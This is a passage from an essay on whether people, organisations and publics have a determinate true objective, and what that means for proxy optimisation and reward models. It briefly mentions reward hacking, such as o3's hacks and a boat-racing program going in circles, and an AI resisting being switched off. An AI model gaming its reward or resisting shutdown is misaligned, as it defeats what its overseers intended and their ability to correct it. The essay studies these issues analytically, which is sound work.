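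The example of the diamond in box B requires only correcting a factual error, but some of Yudkowsky's other examples require choosing which of a person's wishes should have more authority. Fred wants to kill Steve because he hates him, but also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition, because a Fred with less hatred would look back on the wish with horror. To do this, he has to give Fred's wish to be a better person more authority than his wish to kill, a choice most people would agree with.

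Yudkowsky expects that extrapolation will sometimes fail to give a clear answer, and he names three difficulties. "Spread" means that the result is unpredictable, so a person might come to want any of several things. "Muddle" means that the result contradicts itself, as when someone would not want a banana if they got one but would complain if they didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the present person. He concedes that different possible future versions of Fred would probably design different AIs if asked to design one.

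Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, develops this into an objection. He imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. There could also be a treatise that makes its readers lasting altruists if they read it first, but leaves convinced egoists unmoved. Full information requires reading both. Two people could then start with the same values and finish with the same information, yet the one who read the novel first would be an egoist and the one who read the treatise first would be an altruist.

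Somebody has to choose the order of reading to get a single V from this. The person may currently have no opinion about the order, or conflicting ones. Asking their idealised self does not help, because the egoist and the altruist can each approve of the order that produced them. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that cannot agree on a voting procedure to use the best procedure to vote on one. Nguyen's captured academic has the same problem, since reflecting after ten years of chasing citations may lead to a different conclusion than reflecting earlier would have.

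Different routes might still converge, but there is no direct evidence either way because nobody has put a person through anything like full reflection. Carlsmith adds that convergence would not oblige him to accept the result. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealised self might resemble Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, and Carlsmith thinks the friend could reject such a self. A defender of idealisation could answer that the friend's revulsion is one of his values, so a reflection that ignored it was not a good one. But then the defender needs a way to recognise a good reflection before seeing where it leads.

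A person's idealised selves may disagree about a great deal and still agree about some things. Carlsmith thinks none of his plausible idealised selves would devote their resources to eating bricks or torturing cats, so doing either would be a mistake by his own standards. Yudkowsky similarly requires less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose our distant future selves had an 80% chance of placing a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we cannot now understand. He thinks this would probably be a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but perhaps not to encourage anyone to fill their life with them.

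## Does an organisation or a public have a determinate true objective?

Even if every person had a determinate V, an organisation or a public might not, because its members often want different things and somebody has to decide how to combine their wishes. Sociologists argued for decades about what an organisation's goal is. AI developers face a similar question whenever they train one reward model on many people's choices.

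### What an organisation is for

People commonly judge an organisation by comparing its results with its stated goal. In 1960 the sociologist Amitai Etzioni objected that this almost guarantees the organisation will be judged a failure, because stated goals are ideals that real organisations do not reach. Suppose two prisons promise to reform every inmate, and one reforms 30% and the other 20%. Both have broken the promise, and an evaluator who checks only that may not notice that the first prison does much better. Etzioni proposed studying organisations as systems instead, which he thought would avoid certain value judgements.

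His objection does not count against a determinate V, because an unattainable goal can still rank outcomes. If the ideal is to reform every inmate, a prison that reforms 30% does better than one that reforms 20%, even though neither reaches the ideal. The mistake is to treat a prison's distance from the ideal as a measure of how badly its staff are doing.

In 1967, Ephraim Yuchtman and Stanley Seashore developed the systems approach, which judges an organisation by its bargaining position, meaning its success in competing for scarce resources. Since there are many kinds of resource, they concluded that evaluators need an open-ended set of criteria rather than a single one. But Connolly, Conlon and Deutsch point out in *Organizational Effectiveness* that this approach gives most weight to whatever the suppliers of resources want. A charity that pleased its donors but neglected the people it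 was supposed to feed would be judged effective.

*The Study of Organizational Effectiveness* (1972) defended the older approach against these critics. Defenders of that approach could set aside the ideals in an organisation's charter and look for the goals its main decision-makers pursue. If those people agree, the organisation has an objective in a fairly ordinary sense. But Connolly and colleagues cite two studies from the 1960s suggesting that researchers cannot count on strong agreement even among the senior managers of one organisation.

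### Limits in place of a goal

Herbert Simon, who studied decision-making in organisations, argued in 1964 that the goal of an organisation is usually a set of constraints. A hospital manager might need a plan that treats emergencies within four hours, stays within the budget, keeps infections below a certain rate and respects the nurses' contracts. She could call any one of these the goal and the rest constraints, and she would still be looking for the same plans.

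Connolly and colleagues illustrate this with a furnace and a thermostat. One observer may describe the system's purpose as burning as much fuel as possible without exceeding an upper temperature, and another as burning as little as possible without falling below a lower temperature. Both descriptions fit everything the furnace does, even though engineers understand perfectly how it works. As with the chess player whose moves fitted both a wish to win and a wish to lose, more observation would not remove the ambiguity.

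If Simon is right, an organisation's goal can be written as a list of conditions on an outcome *s*:

*g*₁(*s*) ≥ *c*₁, *g*₂(*s*) ≥ *c*₂, …, *g*ₙ(*s*) ≥ *c*ₙ

Each *g* is something the organisation has to provide, and each *c* is the minimum acceptable level. The list separates acceptable outcomes from unacceptable ones, but it does not rank two acceptable outcomes against each other. It also gives no guidance when every available plan breaks some condition, as when an epidemic fills the hospital and the manager has to choose between longer waits and a larger deficit.

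Organisations can often put off such choices. Connolly and colleagues suggest that managers may attend to different groups in turn, satisfying one this year and another the next. An organisation can run this way for years without anybody deciding how much one group's satisfaction is worth relative to another's.

James March, another organisation theorist, doubted that goals always come first. In 1963, he and Richard Cyert described how managers with a pet project, such as cutting costs in somebody else's department, look for a crisis to justify it. March, Michael Cohen and Johan Olsen later argued that people in organisations such as universities often discover what they want by acting. A university might open an evening course because a lecturer has free evenings, find that older students come, and a few years later describe adult education as part of its mission. The university did not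 have that goal before the course began, so an evaluator could not have measured progress towards it then.

March's account suits universities better than organisations with an obvious task. An airline, for example, does not need to run flights to discover that it wants to avoid crashes. Still, the idea that we can best understand organisations as means to a purpose has survived all these criticisms. Stefan Kühl's handbook of the field, *Schlüsselwerke der Organisationsforschung*, describes it as unusually persistent.

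### Different judges, different verdicts

Connolly and colleagues propose giving up the search for a single verdict on an organisation. Owners, employees, customers and regulators become involved with it for different reasons, so they judge it by different criteria. Connolly and colleagues argue that it would be arbitrary to call one of these perspectives correct in advance.

They support this with a 1976 study in which Joseph Molnar and David Rogers compared three ratings of the effectiveness of 110 public agencies and found little agreement. Molnar and Rogers blamed problems with their concepts and methods, while Connolly and colleagues expect different judges to disagree. The result is consistent with both explanations, because ratings, like Campbell's school indicators, can conflict through error or because they measure different things.

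It is always possible to combine the verdicts by adding a rule. In 1978 Michael Keeley proposed judging an organisation by how well it treats the participants who fare worst. Connolly and colleagues reply that a prison would then count as highly ineffective whenever its prisoners were dissatisfied. Keeley's rule produces a determinate objective, but that objective comes from a theory of justice, and nobody could have found it by studying the prison.

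An organisation clearly has an objective when a single group negotiates a shared set of criteria and has enough power to impose them on everybody else. V is then determinate because the group has overruled those who disagreed. Connolly and colleagues accept that this happens, and treat how often it does as a question for research.

### What was the goal in Hanoi?

A 2024 article by John and colleagues opens with the Hanoi rat bounty and was published with twenty commentaries and the authors' response. Several commentators disputed what the goals in its examples were.

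The social psychologist José-Miguel Fernández-Dols argues that the fault often lies with the goal rather than the proxy. He accepts the usual account for goals that people can check physically and for goals that rules create, such as checkmate, but he thinks no single standard can capture an abstract goal such as justice, liberty or hygiene. He sees the counting of dead rats in Hanoi as part of a set of exploitative practices by which the French hoped to build an ideal new France in Asia, rather than as a faulty proxy. The French had put French sewers in a tropical city, where they became a perfect home for rats, and then sent local people into the filth to remove them. In his view, cheating was a way to keep everybody happy under demands that nobody could meet.

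He cites an experiment in which people could earn money by misreporting a coin flip. They cheated when the instructions seemed arbitrary, but not when the instructions were clear and the procedure fair. This makes his account of the villagers plausible, but the laboratory participants were not living under colonial rule, and the payment for rat tails also gave the villagers a good financial reason to breed rats.

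The psychologists Tomer Ullman and Sophie Bridgers, by contrast, think that people offered money for rat tails probably understood that officials wanted the rats dead, and chose to misunderstand. They compare this to a child who, when told to put down a tablet, places it on the table and keeps watching. If they are right, the objective was clear to everyone involved, much as OpenAI's o3 could identify its hacks as not what METR intended.

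John and colleagues doubt that their theory should cover deliberate misunderstandings of this kind. They want to keep proxies numerical so that they can apply the mathematics of optimisation.

Much of the disagreement is about how broad a goal to consider. The officials may have had an impossible plan for Vietnam and also a definite wish for fewer rats. Rat farming made it harder to reduce the number of rats, whether or not the larger plan was possible. Fernández-Dols's reading better explains why there were so many rats, since the bounty did not create the sewers. But it does not show that "fewer rats" was too vague a goal for us to say that the bounty failed to serve it.

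### Science and its missing overseer

Milind Watve, an independent researcher, thinks science is less able than business to correct a bad proxy. The owners of a firm can check its profits directly and correct any internal target that has gone wrong. Universities and funding bodies cannot do the same for science because they have no objective view of its goal, so they may mistake the proxy for progress. Watve calls a proxy "predatory" when it displaces the goal in this way. He also describes how several groups can gain from one proxy at once. Journals want citations, researchers want papers in highly cited journals, and funders avoid having to read the work.

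His main example is research on type 2 diabetes. He complains that researchers have published huge numbers of papers and won lifetime achievement awards without preventing the disease, curing it or reducing deaths from it. Whether or not he is right, the complaint depends on a goal that is easy to state. Outsiders can count deaths from diabetes even if nobody can define scientific progress. His argument that nobody can see the goal works better for string theory, which he also mentions, and other fields that have no comparable figure.

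### Failure relative to a chosen goal

In their response, John and colleagues reject the idea that there is one correct goal. They write that whether a proxy has failed always depends on whom we treat as the regulator and the agent, and on what we treat as the goal. They accept that we can always describe a system as having some goal by which it has not failed. For example, drug addiction is a failure by the standard of the addict's long-term plans, but another commentator, Tuomas Pernu, observes that the brain's dopamine system is working as it should.

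Peacocks are a harder example. The biologist Peter Nonacs argues that a peahen who chooses a showy mate will have showy sons, whom other peahens will choose. The tail then serves her goal of having many descendants, so there is no failure. John and colleagues call this perspective valid but reply that one can also ask about the population. If predators on a neighbouring island caught the peacocks with the longest tails, the birds there would waste less energy on display and be fitter on average.

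Whether a proxy failed depends on the aim it is judged against, but once an aim is chosen, the answer is a matter of fact. Speed is relative in the same way, since a passenger asleep on a train is moving at 100 km/h relative to the track and is stationary relative to the seat. Similarly, the Hanoi bounty failed as a way to reduce the number of rats and succeeded as a way for a villager to earn money. We can establish both facts without deciding which aim was the real one.

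The comparison fails when the chosen goal is unclear. Once a physicist chooses to measure speed relative to the track, the passenger's speed is determined, but choosing "good education" as the goal does not settle whether a school with better readers is better than one with happier pupils. John and colleagues say whose goal to use, but that goal may not rank the outcomes in dispute.

The theory alone cannot establish that a government or a market has failed, although readers may have expected this from a theory of failure. Somebody has to supply the goal first. When John and colleagues discuss firms that profit from addictive products, they write that profit should arguably give way to the goals of individuals. That view is reasonable, but it does not follow from their definitions.

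John and colleagues think Fernández-Dols goes too far in blaming the goals. A number can help an institution look legitimate and also give some information about how well it is doing. If people think an unattainable goal is worthwhile, they can try to make the number more accurate. John and colleagues still agree that some goals, including recreating France in Vietnam, deserve to be abandoned.

### Arrow's theorem

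Perhaps a public's objective is whatever results from combining its members' preferences. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could combine them satisfactorily. Suppose there are at least three options and at least two people, and each person may rank the options in any order. A rule takes all their rankings and produces one consistent ranking for the group. Arrow wanted the rule to meet three conditions.

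- If everybody ranks A above B, the group ranks A above B.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of C.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always become the group's, whatever the others want.

He proved that no rule meets all three conditions for every possible set of rankings.

Majority voting may fail to give a group a consistent ranking even when each member has one. Suppose that three friends are choosing between Argentinian, Brazilian and Chinese food. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

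A group can still have a clear ranking under Arrow's theorem, as the friends would if they had all listed the same order. But no rule can be relied on in every case, so anyone who speaks of the public's V has to say which rule produced it. Arrow also allowed the rule to use only the order in which people rank things. Information about how strongly they feel would make other rules possible.

### How a reward model combines people who disagree

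Developers who train a reward model on many people's comparisons are using such a rule, whether or not they chose it. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed in 2024 that the standard method amounts to the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting system. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the method's underlying equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on ranking players in a tournament.

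An answer's Borda score is the share of people who prefer it to another answer, averaged over the other answers. Training raises an answer's reward if the answer wins more comparisons than its current reward predicts, and lowers the reward if it wins fewer. The process settles when each answer's predicted share of wins equals its actual share, which is its Borda score. Answers with a higher reward have a higher predicted share, so the rewards end up in the same order as the Borda scores. The match is exact if there are unlimited comparisons and the model can give each answer any reward.

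Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Each answer's score below is the sum of the shares of people who prefer it to each of the other two.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

B wins, although most people like A best. If developers show every pair equally often, B's fitted reward is about 0.31 higher than A's. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap implies that 58% of people prefer B to A, but only 40% do.

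Now suppose that the developers never show anyone C. A beats B by 60% to 40%, so A gets the higher reward. Nobody has changed their mind about A or B, and nobody had ranked C first. The Borda count violates Arrow's second condition, so here the answer that the language model learns to give depends on whether the developers include C.

If developers draw the answers for each comparison at random, B wins when C makes up more than a fifth of the answers, and A wins when C makes up less. Language models often write many versions of the same answer, so the winner may depend on how many paraphrases of C a model produced. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies, but somebody must first choose how to measure the similarity between two answers.

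When preparing the data, many developers ask several people about each pair and keep only the majority's choice, treating the minority votes as noise. This replaces one voting system with another, so it can also change the winner. In the example, A then beats both other answers and gets the highest reward.

It is hard to say which answer the reward model should favour. A majority prefers A to each alternative, but 40% of people put A last, while B is everybody's first or second choice. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favours this kind of compromise, and that critics accuse it of rewarding blandness. Everyone's full ranking is already known in this example, so no further fact about the rankings could settle the question.

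### How strongly people feel

How strongly people feel might settle it. If the 60% barely prefer A to B and the 40% detest A, B seems the better choice. If the 60% love A and the 40% hardly mind it, A seems better. Ordinary comparisons cannot distinguish these cases, because a slight preference and a strong one may lead to the same click. Halpern and colleagues show that two populations can make identical choices overall while differing in which answer gives them more total satisfaction.

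Better data can reduce this problem. Under certain assumptions, asking each person for two comparisons instead of one is enough to recover the mix of preferences in the population. How long a person takes to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel.

Even complete data would leave a choice about how to combine the results. Halpern and colleagues imagine one answer that gives everyone a satisfaction of 2, and another that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The totals are equal, but if developers multiply the scores, the first answer scores higher, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. Developers who combine these scores also assume that one person's 3 means the same as another's.

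### When everybody agrees

In the 60–40 example, all the voters prefer B to C. If a public has determinate preferences, they must include the unanimous ones. The Borda count preserves these, but a real reward model may not, because it calculates rewards from features of the answers and cannot set each answer's reward separately.

Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) give a simple illustration of this limit in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*. Suppose the reward is a weight multiplied by one feature, such as length, and three answers have lengths of 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight ranks the longest answer first and a negative weight ranks the shortest first, so no weight can put the middle answer first, even if everybody likes it best. Adding features loosens the limits, but earlier work proved that the usual training methods can still reverse a unanimous preference.

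Nasipuri and colleagues add a separate correction to each answer's reward and look for the smallest corrections that restore the preferences of unanimous groups and majorities. The corrections apply only to answers that people have already compared, so a developer cannot use them on new ones. A second version therefore also penalises the mistakes that remain without the corrections. On a set of real preferences, this version violated about 16% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than standard training of the same kind of model. When majority preferences form a cycle, the method has to ignore some of them.

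These reversals are errors by any reasonable standard. A developer can tell that a reward model is wrong to rank C above B without a theory of how to weigh the 60% against the 40%.

### Doing without a single ranking

Some researchers avoid reducing a disagreement to one score. In Nash learning from human feedback, developers look for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in a vote. For the three friends, this means choosing each cuisine a third of the time. Halpern and colleagues report that when developers have one comparison from each person, this method limits the worst possible loss of total satisfaction about as well as any method can. The guarantee takes total satisfaction as V, so developers still have to choose a V.

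The method also does little for a minority when one answer beats all the others. In the 60–40 example, it would always give A. Developers who want the minority's answer to appear some of the time can train a separate reward model for each group and have the system choose among them at random. B would then appear 40% of the time. They can also fit a model to each user, although Halpern and colleagues warn that this may reinforce what people already think. Each of these designs replaces a single V with several, and somebody has to decide when to use each one.

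### Goals that nearly everyone shares

A defender of the standard picture can reply that many public goals are not like the choice between A and B. Almost everyone wants fewer people to die of disease, fewer bridges to collapse and fewer patients to wait a year for an operation. Propper and colleagues thought such wide agreement helped explain why England's waiting-time targets worked. Halpern and colleagues report that standard reward models have done well on tasks where the people making the comparisons mostly agree.

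This reply is right about many comparisons. If two health policies cost the same and differ only in that one prevents a hundred more deaths, almost everyone would readily choose that one, and a government can know it should do the same without solving Arrow's problem.

People who agree on a goal may still disagree about how to measure it. Suppose one programme saves ten people aged 80, who will each live another five years, and another saves four people aged 20, who will each live another sixty. The first prevents more deaths, but the second adds more years of life (240, compared with 50). People who all want "fewer deaths" may disagree about which to fund.

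The goal also competes with other things that people want. A motorway speed limit of 30 km/h would prevent many deaths, but few drivers would vote for it. If asked, nearly all drivers would say they want fewer road deaths, but we could not infer from this whether they would accept a limit of 110 instead of 120.

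## Does the warning about proxies hold without a determinate true objective?

Two drivers who disagree about whether a speed limit should be 110 or 120 km/h would probably both object if a transport ministry abolished the limits outside schools to maximise average speed. Neither needs a complete ranking of transport policies to see the mistake. Neth discusses three conditions under which maximising a proxy goes wrong and works out how much each assumes about V. We can use his results to judge how far agreement like the drivers' supports the warning about proxies.

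### How much each condition assumes

All three conditions build on the result from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that a machine maximising an incomplete proxy drives every omitted feature to its minimum. Each adds a different reason for calling that outcome bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed Compactness, and Neth proposed the two Balance conditions as improvements on it.

| Condition | What it requires | What then follows | What it assumes about V |
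|---|---|---|---|
| Compactness | Among affordable states with V above any given level, moving far enough in any direction leaves the set | V ends below any level you choose, if the minimum of some omitted feature is low enough | Numbers fixed up to scale and zero point |
| Minimal Balance | In every best feasible state, some omitted feature is above its minimum | The maximised proxy misses the best state | A best state |
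| Actual Balance | Some omitted feature starts above its minimum, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the start | The maximised proxy ends worse than the start | An ordering, which may be incomplete |

Temperature is fixed except for the choice of unit and zero point. Celsius and Fahrenheit assign different numbers, but they agree on whether the gap between a cool day and a warm one is larger than the gap between a warm day and a hot one. If V is like temperature, there are facts about which of two outcomes is better and about how much better it is.

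Neth thinks Compactness is too weak to show that a proxy does harm. Compactness holds in his example, where V is the sum of happiness, *x*, and beauty, *y*, yet maximising happiness starting from (2, 2) improves the world. If beauty could fall to −1 instead of stopping at zero, V would drop from 4 to about 3.29 and the machine would have done harm. The theorem describes what would happen if the minimum were low enough, but Compactness does not guarantee that it is.

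He also thinks the condition is too strong, because it excludes every V with a lower limit. Suppose we replace V in the example with

1 / (1 + e^(−(*x* + *y*)))

which always lies between 0 and 1. The new function ranks every pair of states as before, and maximising happiness from (3, 3) still makes things worse. But Compactness now fails. The condition considers which states are affordable and ignores the minimums, so it includes states in which beauty is minus a million, and even these score above 0. The set of affordable states that score at least 0 therefore never ends. A change that leaves every comparison the same cannot affect whether the machine left the world worse than it found it, so Compactness must depend on something irrelevant to the warning.

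Minimal Balance depends on hardly any of the numbers. Neth imagines a university department that maximises its publication count. If the best possible department would publish some significant work, maximising the count cannot produce that department, however the inferior departments are ranked. He also compares the features to people dividing a fixed budget, where a good settlement would rarely leave everyone the proxy omits with the least possible amount. Missing the best state may not be a great loss, however. Starting from (2, 2), maximising the proxy misses the best state but is still better than doing nothing.

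Actual Balance compares the result with the starting point instead. The department's papers have some significance today, and the department would be worse than it is now if it published only worthless papers, however many. In that case maximising the count must eventually do harm. Neth defends the condition by appealing to Chesterton's fence, the principle that people should not remove a fence until they know why somebody put it there. People who cannot measure everything that matters should hesitate before changing the world radically, even though it may be far from ideal.

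Neth adds in passing that the ordering of states behind Actual Balance need not be complete. His theorem does not cover incomplete orderings, because it concerns functions that give every state a number, but the reasoning extends to them easily. It requires only that the starting state rank above every feasible state in which the omitted feature is at its minimum.

Incomplete orderings cause more trouble for Minimal Balance, even though it seems to assume less. Someone torn between law and music may have no best career, only two careers that no other career beats. A condition about the best state then has nothing to apply to unless we apply it separately to each acceptable ranking of the careers.

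### A range of acceptable weights

Suppose there is no fact about exactly how much beauty is worth relative to happiness, but some answers are acceptable and others are not. The calculation that follows extends Neth's example and does not come from his paper. Replace V = *x* + *y* with

V = *wx* + (1 − *w*)*y*

where *w* is the weight on happiness. A weight of 0.5 gives the original ranking. The starting state (3, 3) scores 3 whatever the weight, and the final state (4.25, 0) scores 4.25*w*. The maximised proxy therefore leaves things worse than the start for every *w* below about 0.71, and better for every *w* above it.

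| Weight on happiness, *w* | V at the start | V after maximising the proxy | Highest feasible V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 1.27 | 3.44 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2.12 | 3.32 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 2.55 | 3.35 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 3.40 | 3.60 |
| 0.96 | 3 | 4.08 | 4.08 |

If the acceptable weights run from 0.3 to 0.6, V is not determinate, because the best feasible state depends on the weight. But the machine did harm under all of these weights. If the acceptable weights run from 0.3 to 0.8, whether it did harm also depends on the weight, so there is no fact about whether the machine improved the world. The warning therefore holds only if the machine did harm under every acceptable weight.

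A weaker criticism can still hold despite the disagreement. The machine passed up the state (4, 2), which is better than its final state on every acceptable weight, from 0.3 to 0.8. Maximising happiness leads to the best feasible state only when *w* reaches 0.95.

If the machine starts at (2, 2), the threshold falls to about 0.47, so weights from 0.3 to 0.6 no longer agree.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a more practical example, a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they put only revenue and engagement in the proxy because these are easier to measure. The squares of the four features cannot add up to more than 100. To continue the calculation, suppose that each feature starts at 4 and cannot go below zero. Suppose also that revenue and engagement have a combined weight of *w*,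 diversity and well-being have the rest, and each pair splits its weight equally. Maximising the sum of revenue and engagement raises each of them to about 7.07 and reduces the other two to zero. The result is worse than the start for every *w* below about 0.57. This includes equal weights on all four features, where *w* is 0.5, but a company that cared somewhat more about revenue could deny that its system had done any harm.

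Developers rarely collect data that would reveal the range of weights a person finds acceptable. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that people who compare answers for AI training generally have to choose one and cannot call them incomparable. It represents incomplete preferences by several utility functions, and concludes that the current procedure is "flawed from the start". Somebody who accepts every weight from 0.3 to 0.8 will still click on an answer, and a reward model fitted to those clicks can give the impression of a single weight. The forced choice loses information only in hard comparisons, where the acceptable valuations disagree.

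Having a range of acceptable weights is different from not knowing which weight is right. *When Goodharting is optimal* describes a robot that assigns probabilities to two reward functions, each of which rewards it for every turn it spends on a different square. Going to the more promising square and staying there can be the best policy given what the robot knows, even though it may look like blindly pursuing a proxy.

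The same reasoning could justify maximising happiness if there were a right weight. Suppose it is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.85. From (3, 3), maximising the proxy lowers V by 0.45 in the first case and raises it by 0.61 in the second, so it raises V on average. If both weights are merely acceptable, neither has a probability of being right, and there is no obvious reason to follow this average. Unlike Actual Balance, averaging also depends on how the two valuations are scaled relative to each other. Doubling every score under the weight of 0.6 changes none of that valuation's rankings, but it turns the average gain into a loss.

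### Does the absence of V make the problem worse?

A reader who commented on Steiner's case against "True Values" thought that the warning did not depend on them. The reader argued that Goodhart's law is an impossibility result, and that someone proving something cannot be done should grant the other side as much as possible. If AI developers cannot safely rely on proxies even when a true objective V exists, the absence of V does not make proxies safe. The reader expected the difficulty to be worse without V, or at least different.

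The argument is that if optimizing a proxy fails when there is a true objective V, it must also fail when there is none. Reasoning like this, from an easier case to a harder one, is usually right because success means the same thing in both cases. Removing V, however, removes the standard for success. If nothing made one outcome better than another, a machine that drove beauty to zero would not have failed at anything. Steiner raised this difficulty in his reply, asking how anyone could talk formally about misalignment without a unique standard for judging the results.

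The argument partly holds if a set of acceptable valuations replaces the single true objective. Neth's theorems apply to any valuation V that meets their conditions, so if every acceptable V meets Actual Balance for the same omitted feature, the machine ends in a worse state than it started in according to each of them. This conclusion doesn't require knowing which V is true, or assuming that any of them is.

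Other impossibility results carry over less well to an indeterminate V, because they construct a different proxy for each V. Cross and colleagues proved that a proxy with the wrong weights can lead to any state in which no feature can rise without another falling. Suppose that such a state counts as catastrophic when V is 2 or less. In Neth's example, the state with no beauty is then catastrophic if the weight is 0.3, and the state with no happiness is catastrophic if the weight is 0.8. No state of this kind is catastrophic on both weights, so no single proxy that leads to such a state is catastrophic on both.

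*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* depends on V in another way, because it measures a proxy by how much information the proxy contains about the true reward. If several rewards are acceptable and none is the true one, the proxy may contain a different amount of information about each.

The reader's conclusion that the problem gets worse is therefore too strong. Maximising happiness from (3, 3) would definitely do harm if *w* were definitely 0.6, but if every weight from 0.6 to 0.9 is acceptable, there is no fact about whether it does. The indeterminacy thus removes a definite failure, but it also makes it impossible to show that the machine made things better. This doesn't help a developer show that a proxy is safe, so the reader was right that the absence of V is not reassuring.

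### Comparing interpretations of a person

Steiner answers by comparing interpretations of a person's values with one another. He uses "Absolute Goodhart" for the usual picture, in which a proxy departs from a person's true values. In "Relative Goodhart", one interpretation replaces the proxy, and the other reasonable interpretations replace the true values. The warning is then that making the world extremely good under one interpretation is often bad under others.

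Weights of 0.3 and 0.8 can represent two interpretations of the same person. The best feasible state for a weight of 0.3 is about (2.58, 3.81), which scores only 2.83 when the weight is 0.8. The best state for a weight of 0.8 is (4, 2), which scores 2.6 when the weight is 0.3. The starting state scores 3 under both weights, so optimizing for either interpretation gives a worse result under the other than doing nothing. The balanced state (3.32, 3.32) scores 3.32 under every weight, so it improves on the starting state under any interpretation.

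Steiner recommends avoiding situations in which reasonable interpretations disagree. He imagines ten models of a person's taste in food. Nine of them give one meal 2 out of 10, and the tenth gives it 1,000 out of 10. The average is about 102, so a system that averaged the models would choose this meal over one that all ten rated 8. Averaging would make sense if one of the models were correct and each were equally likely to be it. Steiner thinks none of the models is the correct one, so a designer may reasonably give more weight to the low ratings.

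But a system that avoided all unfamiliar situations might have no options left. Another reader pointed out that every option may be unfamiliar when the future differs from the past, especially if people want AI systems to invent new technologies.

Under Relative Goodhart, the single-minded pursuit of one preference can count as a failure. For example, somebody who likes both dancing and sugar would not want an AI system to keep them at home eating sugar. Most of the standard examples also count as failures. The boat-racing program that went round in circles failed on any reasonable interpretation of what its designers wanted.

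It allows some criticisms that are hard to express in the usual picture. Steiner describes an AI system that settles every evenly balanced moral dilemma by choosing whichever option produces more paperclips. If V scores the options in each dilemma equally, no single decision lowers V, but people would still object to the pattern. He attributes the objection to meta-preferences, which are preferences about how others should interpret one's values and settle conflicts among those values.

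Relative Goodhart requires a judgement about which interpretations are reasonable. Maria, the weak chess player, makes moves that also fit a wish to lose. If that interpretation counted, helping her to win would be a failure. Armstrong and Mindermann found that, for any assistance, some compatible reward makes it look bad, so if every interpretation counted, anything an assistant could do would count as a failure. Steiner would use Maria's meta-preferences to choose between interpretations, but an AI system would have to infer these too, using a method of interpretation it already had. Steiner accepts this circularity and grants that what the system learns will depend on where it starts.

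Comparing interpretations also cannot reveal a mistake they all share, just as Gao's experiment could not reveal errors common to the gold model and its proxies. When two reasonable interpretations conflict, the comparison does not show which one to prefer. In the usual picture, any divergence between U and V counts against U. But with weights of 0.3 and 0.8, each ideal fails by the other's standard, and neither has priority.

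### What the remedies presuppose

Decision theorists have proved that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms acts as if maximising some utility function. Neth argues that obeying the axioms cannot replace the search for a proxy, because an AI system could obey them and still kill everyone. The theorems also usually require complete preferences, which people may not have.

A more promising remedy is to change the proxy before it does harm. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's version, the machine trades off only two features at a time. People would have to know which two to choose and make sure the machine left every other feature unchanged, including features nobody can measure. The proof also assumes Compactness, which Neth rejects.

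This remedy can require a more determinate V than the warning does. At (3.32, 3.32) all resources are in use, and happiness and beauty take the same resources to increase. The machine should give up some happiness for beauty if happiness has a weight of 0.3, and some beauty for happiness if the weight is 0.6. Both weights imply that maximising happiness alone would be harmful, so people could know that a proxy was dangerous without knowing how to correct it. Using several proxies and requiring good results on all of them avoids some of this difficulty, but Neth notes that the set may still omit something important.

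His remaining proposal, which he calls chill optimisation, is to maximise the best available proxy, stop when things get worse, and then look for a better proxy. This requires knowing only whether V is rising or falling, not by how much. It is not guaranteed to reach the best state, or even to bring an improvement, because V may fall immediately.

Stopping after a decline also does not require predicting where the decline will begin, a prediction Maier and colleagues think is impossible. Karwowski and colleagues' early-stopping rule requires a known limit on how far the proxy can differ from the true reward. Under Goldilocks' Law, some proxy helps if people constrain the agent enough, but choosing the right constraint would also require information about the true reward.

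A decline can be hard to notice. The harm may appear years after its cause, or affect something that nobody measures. Things may also get worse for unrelated reasons, such as a natural disaster, while the proxy is doing good. Institutions may have legal reasons to keep a failing target. An AI system may resist being switched off, though Neth thinks preventing this is probably easier than finding the right proxy for every state.

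If several valuations are acceptable, people also have to agree on what counts as getting worse. Suppose a machine starts at (3, 3), uses up the spare resources to reach (3.58, 3), and then begins to give up beauty for happiness. If the acceptable weights run from 0.3 to 0.6, V falls from that point on under all of them, so everyone can agree to stop there. Under a weight of 0.8, V keeps rising until the machine reaches (4, 2). If weights up to 0.8 are acceptable, stopping as soon as any valuation falls leaves the world at (3.58, 3), which is better than the start under every acceptable weight. Waiting until every valuation falls takes the world to (4, 2), which is worse than the start under every weight below 0.5.

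## Is the proxy-and-true-objective picture a normative commitment?

Choosing (3.58, 3) gives every acceptable valuation a veto, while choosing (4, 2) favours people who care most about happiness over people who care most about beauty. Which is fairer is a moral question that Neth's mathematics does not settle, but it arises only when somebody uses V to run a machine. Some critics argue more broadly that people take a moral position as soon as they describe a failure in terms of a proxy U and a true objective V.

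That position could include any of four claims:

- One scale can rank all the goods at stake.
- People had this ranking before they had the measure.
- Somebody has the authority to say what the ranking is.
- People who depart from it are making a mistake or gaming the measure, and are not disagreeing with it.

### What the picture requires

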